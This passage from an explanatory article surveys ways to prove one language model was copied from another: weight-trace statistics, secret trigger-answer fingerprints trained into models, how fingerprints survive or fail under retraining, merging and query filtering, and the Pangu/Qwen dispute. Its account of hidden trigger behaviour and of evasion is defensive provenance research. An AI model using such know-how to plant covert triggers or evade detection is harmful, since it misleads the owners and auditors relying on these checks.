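The factor `n!`, the number of possible orders, corrects for having picked the best one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with *n* = 896, the trace counts as evidence only if it exceeds about 102.

Zhang and Goldstein replaced this model's token table with an empty one for a different vocabulary and trained the model further. After 1.64 billion tokens the trace was 94.5, which isn't significant. After 12 billion it was 325.9, with *p* about 10^−20,806, because the new table had taken its orientation from the old layers around it. This result rules out coincidence only if the formula's assumptions hold, and the chance that they don't is far greater than 1 in 10^20,806.

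They also trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two sets of text. Models matched if they shared starting weights, but not if they shared only training text. The test should therefore not flag a distilled model that began from its own random weights. However, two teams' models would match if they happened to start from identical random weights, even if neither team had copied the other.

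Adding noise doesn't hide a theft. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the values in the token table of Llama-3.2-3B, the model's MMLU score fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to chance, but the trace stayed above 99% of its maximum. They acknowledge that more elaborate transformations of the weights might still escape the method.

LeaFBench, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also uses, allows a comparison of methods on 149 models derived from seven base models. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF detected 63.4% of related pairs, HuRef 94.3% and Zhang and Goldstein's own method 100%. HuRef did better than REEF here but worse on the heavily altered models in the table above, probably because LeaFBench contains no pruned or enlarged models. A benchmark average may not cover the changes someone suspects, so it helps to check how each method handles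 those changes.

### Recognising a model by its answers

All of these comparisons require the suspect model's weights. If the thief runs the model as a hosted service, the owner can only ask it questions. The owner can prepare for this by training the model, before release, to give secret answers to secret questions. Those answers can later identify the model, much as the planted responses in DyePack reveal that a model has trained on a benchmark.

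Suppose the owner writes ten questions and uses a keyed hash to choose each answer from a list of 256 words. A model that wasn't trained on these pairs would give five or more of the ten answers by chance about once in four billion tries, so the owner still has a strong case even if later retraining removes half the answers. Chain & Hash, a scheme described in *ImF* (2025), also uses cryptography to select its secret pairs.

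The calculation only works if the owner chose the pairs in advance. Otherwise, someone could question a rival's model until it gave ten peculiar answers, and then claim to have planted them. The owner can prevent this by publishing a hash of the questions and answers before release, which fixes the pairs without revealing them. A judge should give little weight to a fingerprint if its owner can't show when they chose it.

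A thief who monitors incoming requests may notice questions that look like nonsense and block them. *ImF* criticises existing schemes because their answers are barely related to their questions. *FPEdit* (2025) uses natural-sounding questions, whose average perplexity of 43 is within the range of ordinary requests.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists retraining, compression, pruning and merging as the main threats to these fingerprints. They withstand some much better than others:

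- In tests of *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their secret answers after retraining on two public datasets, and the answers also survived storage at lower precision.
- *FPEdit*'s answers survived lower precision almost perfectly, but fewer survived merging as the share of an unmarked model grew. Averaging the weights dilutes the small changes that produce the secret answers.
- *EverTracer* (2025) avoids secret questions altogether. It tests whether the suspect has memorised certain texts, using the membership inference described earlier, but it needs token probabilities. Its resistance to deliberate erasure is unknown.

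An owner who planted no identifying mark in a model can test a suspect model for distinctive knowledge. Zhang and Goldstein mention a dispute over Llama3-V, in which investigators asked the model about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. It gave the same readings as MiniCPM, a Chinese model trained on such inscriptions. Few developers would have this data, so the shared knowledge was much stronger evidence of copying than a shared writing style.

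Ordinary answers are weaker evidence. Recent research found that models of different origin give nearly identical replies to many open-ended questions, and Zhang and Goldstein warn that this limits how well answers can prove that two models share weights. Distillation can also make a student model's answers resemble its teacher's.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said it trained the model from scratch. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets others build on it, so the dispute was about credit and whether Huawei's account was true, rather than about theft.

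*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from a comparison of Pangu's weights with Qwen's. Each layer of a language model contains four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O, that control how it combines information from different tokens. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each table, which gave four curves per model showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They measured how closely Pangu's curves followed Qwen's using the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 for curves of the same shape.

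The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found close matches where one model was publicly known to derive from another, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had built from one of its own smaller models. The group alleges that Huawei did the same with Qwen2.5-14B.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied within days that it had built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model. It said that some of the code drew on open-source projects, which it had credited as their licences required. Critics also objected that the same calculation gives high scores to models from unrelated companies.

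This objection has some force, because smooth curves correlate easily. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98, although they share only a rising trend. If the spread of the weights tends to change with depth in similar ways under similar designs and training methods, unrelated models will have similar curves. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so a model with 48 layers provides far fewer than 48 independent observations, and a standard significance test will overstate the evidence.

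The comparison group was also small, with twelve models forming 66 pairs, some of them from the same family. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A score of 0.927 is unusual in that group, but 66 pairs are too few to tell whether unrelated models would score that high once in a hundred pairs or once in a million.

The statistic nevertheless detected 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1% in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on LeaFBench, so it is hard to dismiss as meaningless. But the benchmark doesn't cover a small model enlarged into a mixture of experts, which is what the group alleges, and a false-positive rate of 1% is high for an accusation of fraud. A host that compared 10,000 unrelated pairs would wrongly flag about 100 of them as related.

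The paper also makes claims that its data don't support. It alleges that Huawei's staff probably knew about "misconduct", which correlations between weights cannot show. It gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. These problems don't make the correlations wrong, but they are a reason for someone else to check them. In their 2026 revision, Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

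Huawei could do more than its critics to establish whether its model was derived from Qwen. Developers normally save copies of a model throughout training, and the earliest copies of one trained from scratch contain nearly random weights. An independent examiner could check whether Huawei's saved copies show the released model developing from random weights, with no point at which Qwen's weights were introduced.

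### What a match proves

A strong match between weights can establish that two models are related by descent, but not which came first or whether both came from a third. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method can't yet reconstruct such family trees. An owner can supply the missing evidence with dated training records or a watermark that it embedded before the suspect model appeared.

Descent doesn't prove theft either. The suspect model's developer may have had a licence, or may have downloaded the file in good faith from someone who had stolen it. A mark that records when and where a copy was made narrows the search to one server, but an investigator still needs access logs to find out who took the file from there.

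The strongest tests also need access to the suspect model's weights, which a dishonest company won't hand over voluntarily. An owner might first ask the model secret questions through an ordinary account, then use the answers to persuade a court to order an inspection of the weights. An examiner could then compare the two models without giving either side the other's.

Even a conclusive result doesn't recover the stolen copies, and the owner has nothing to test if the thief uses the model without publishing the weights or letting outsiders query it.
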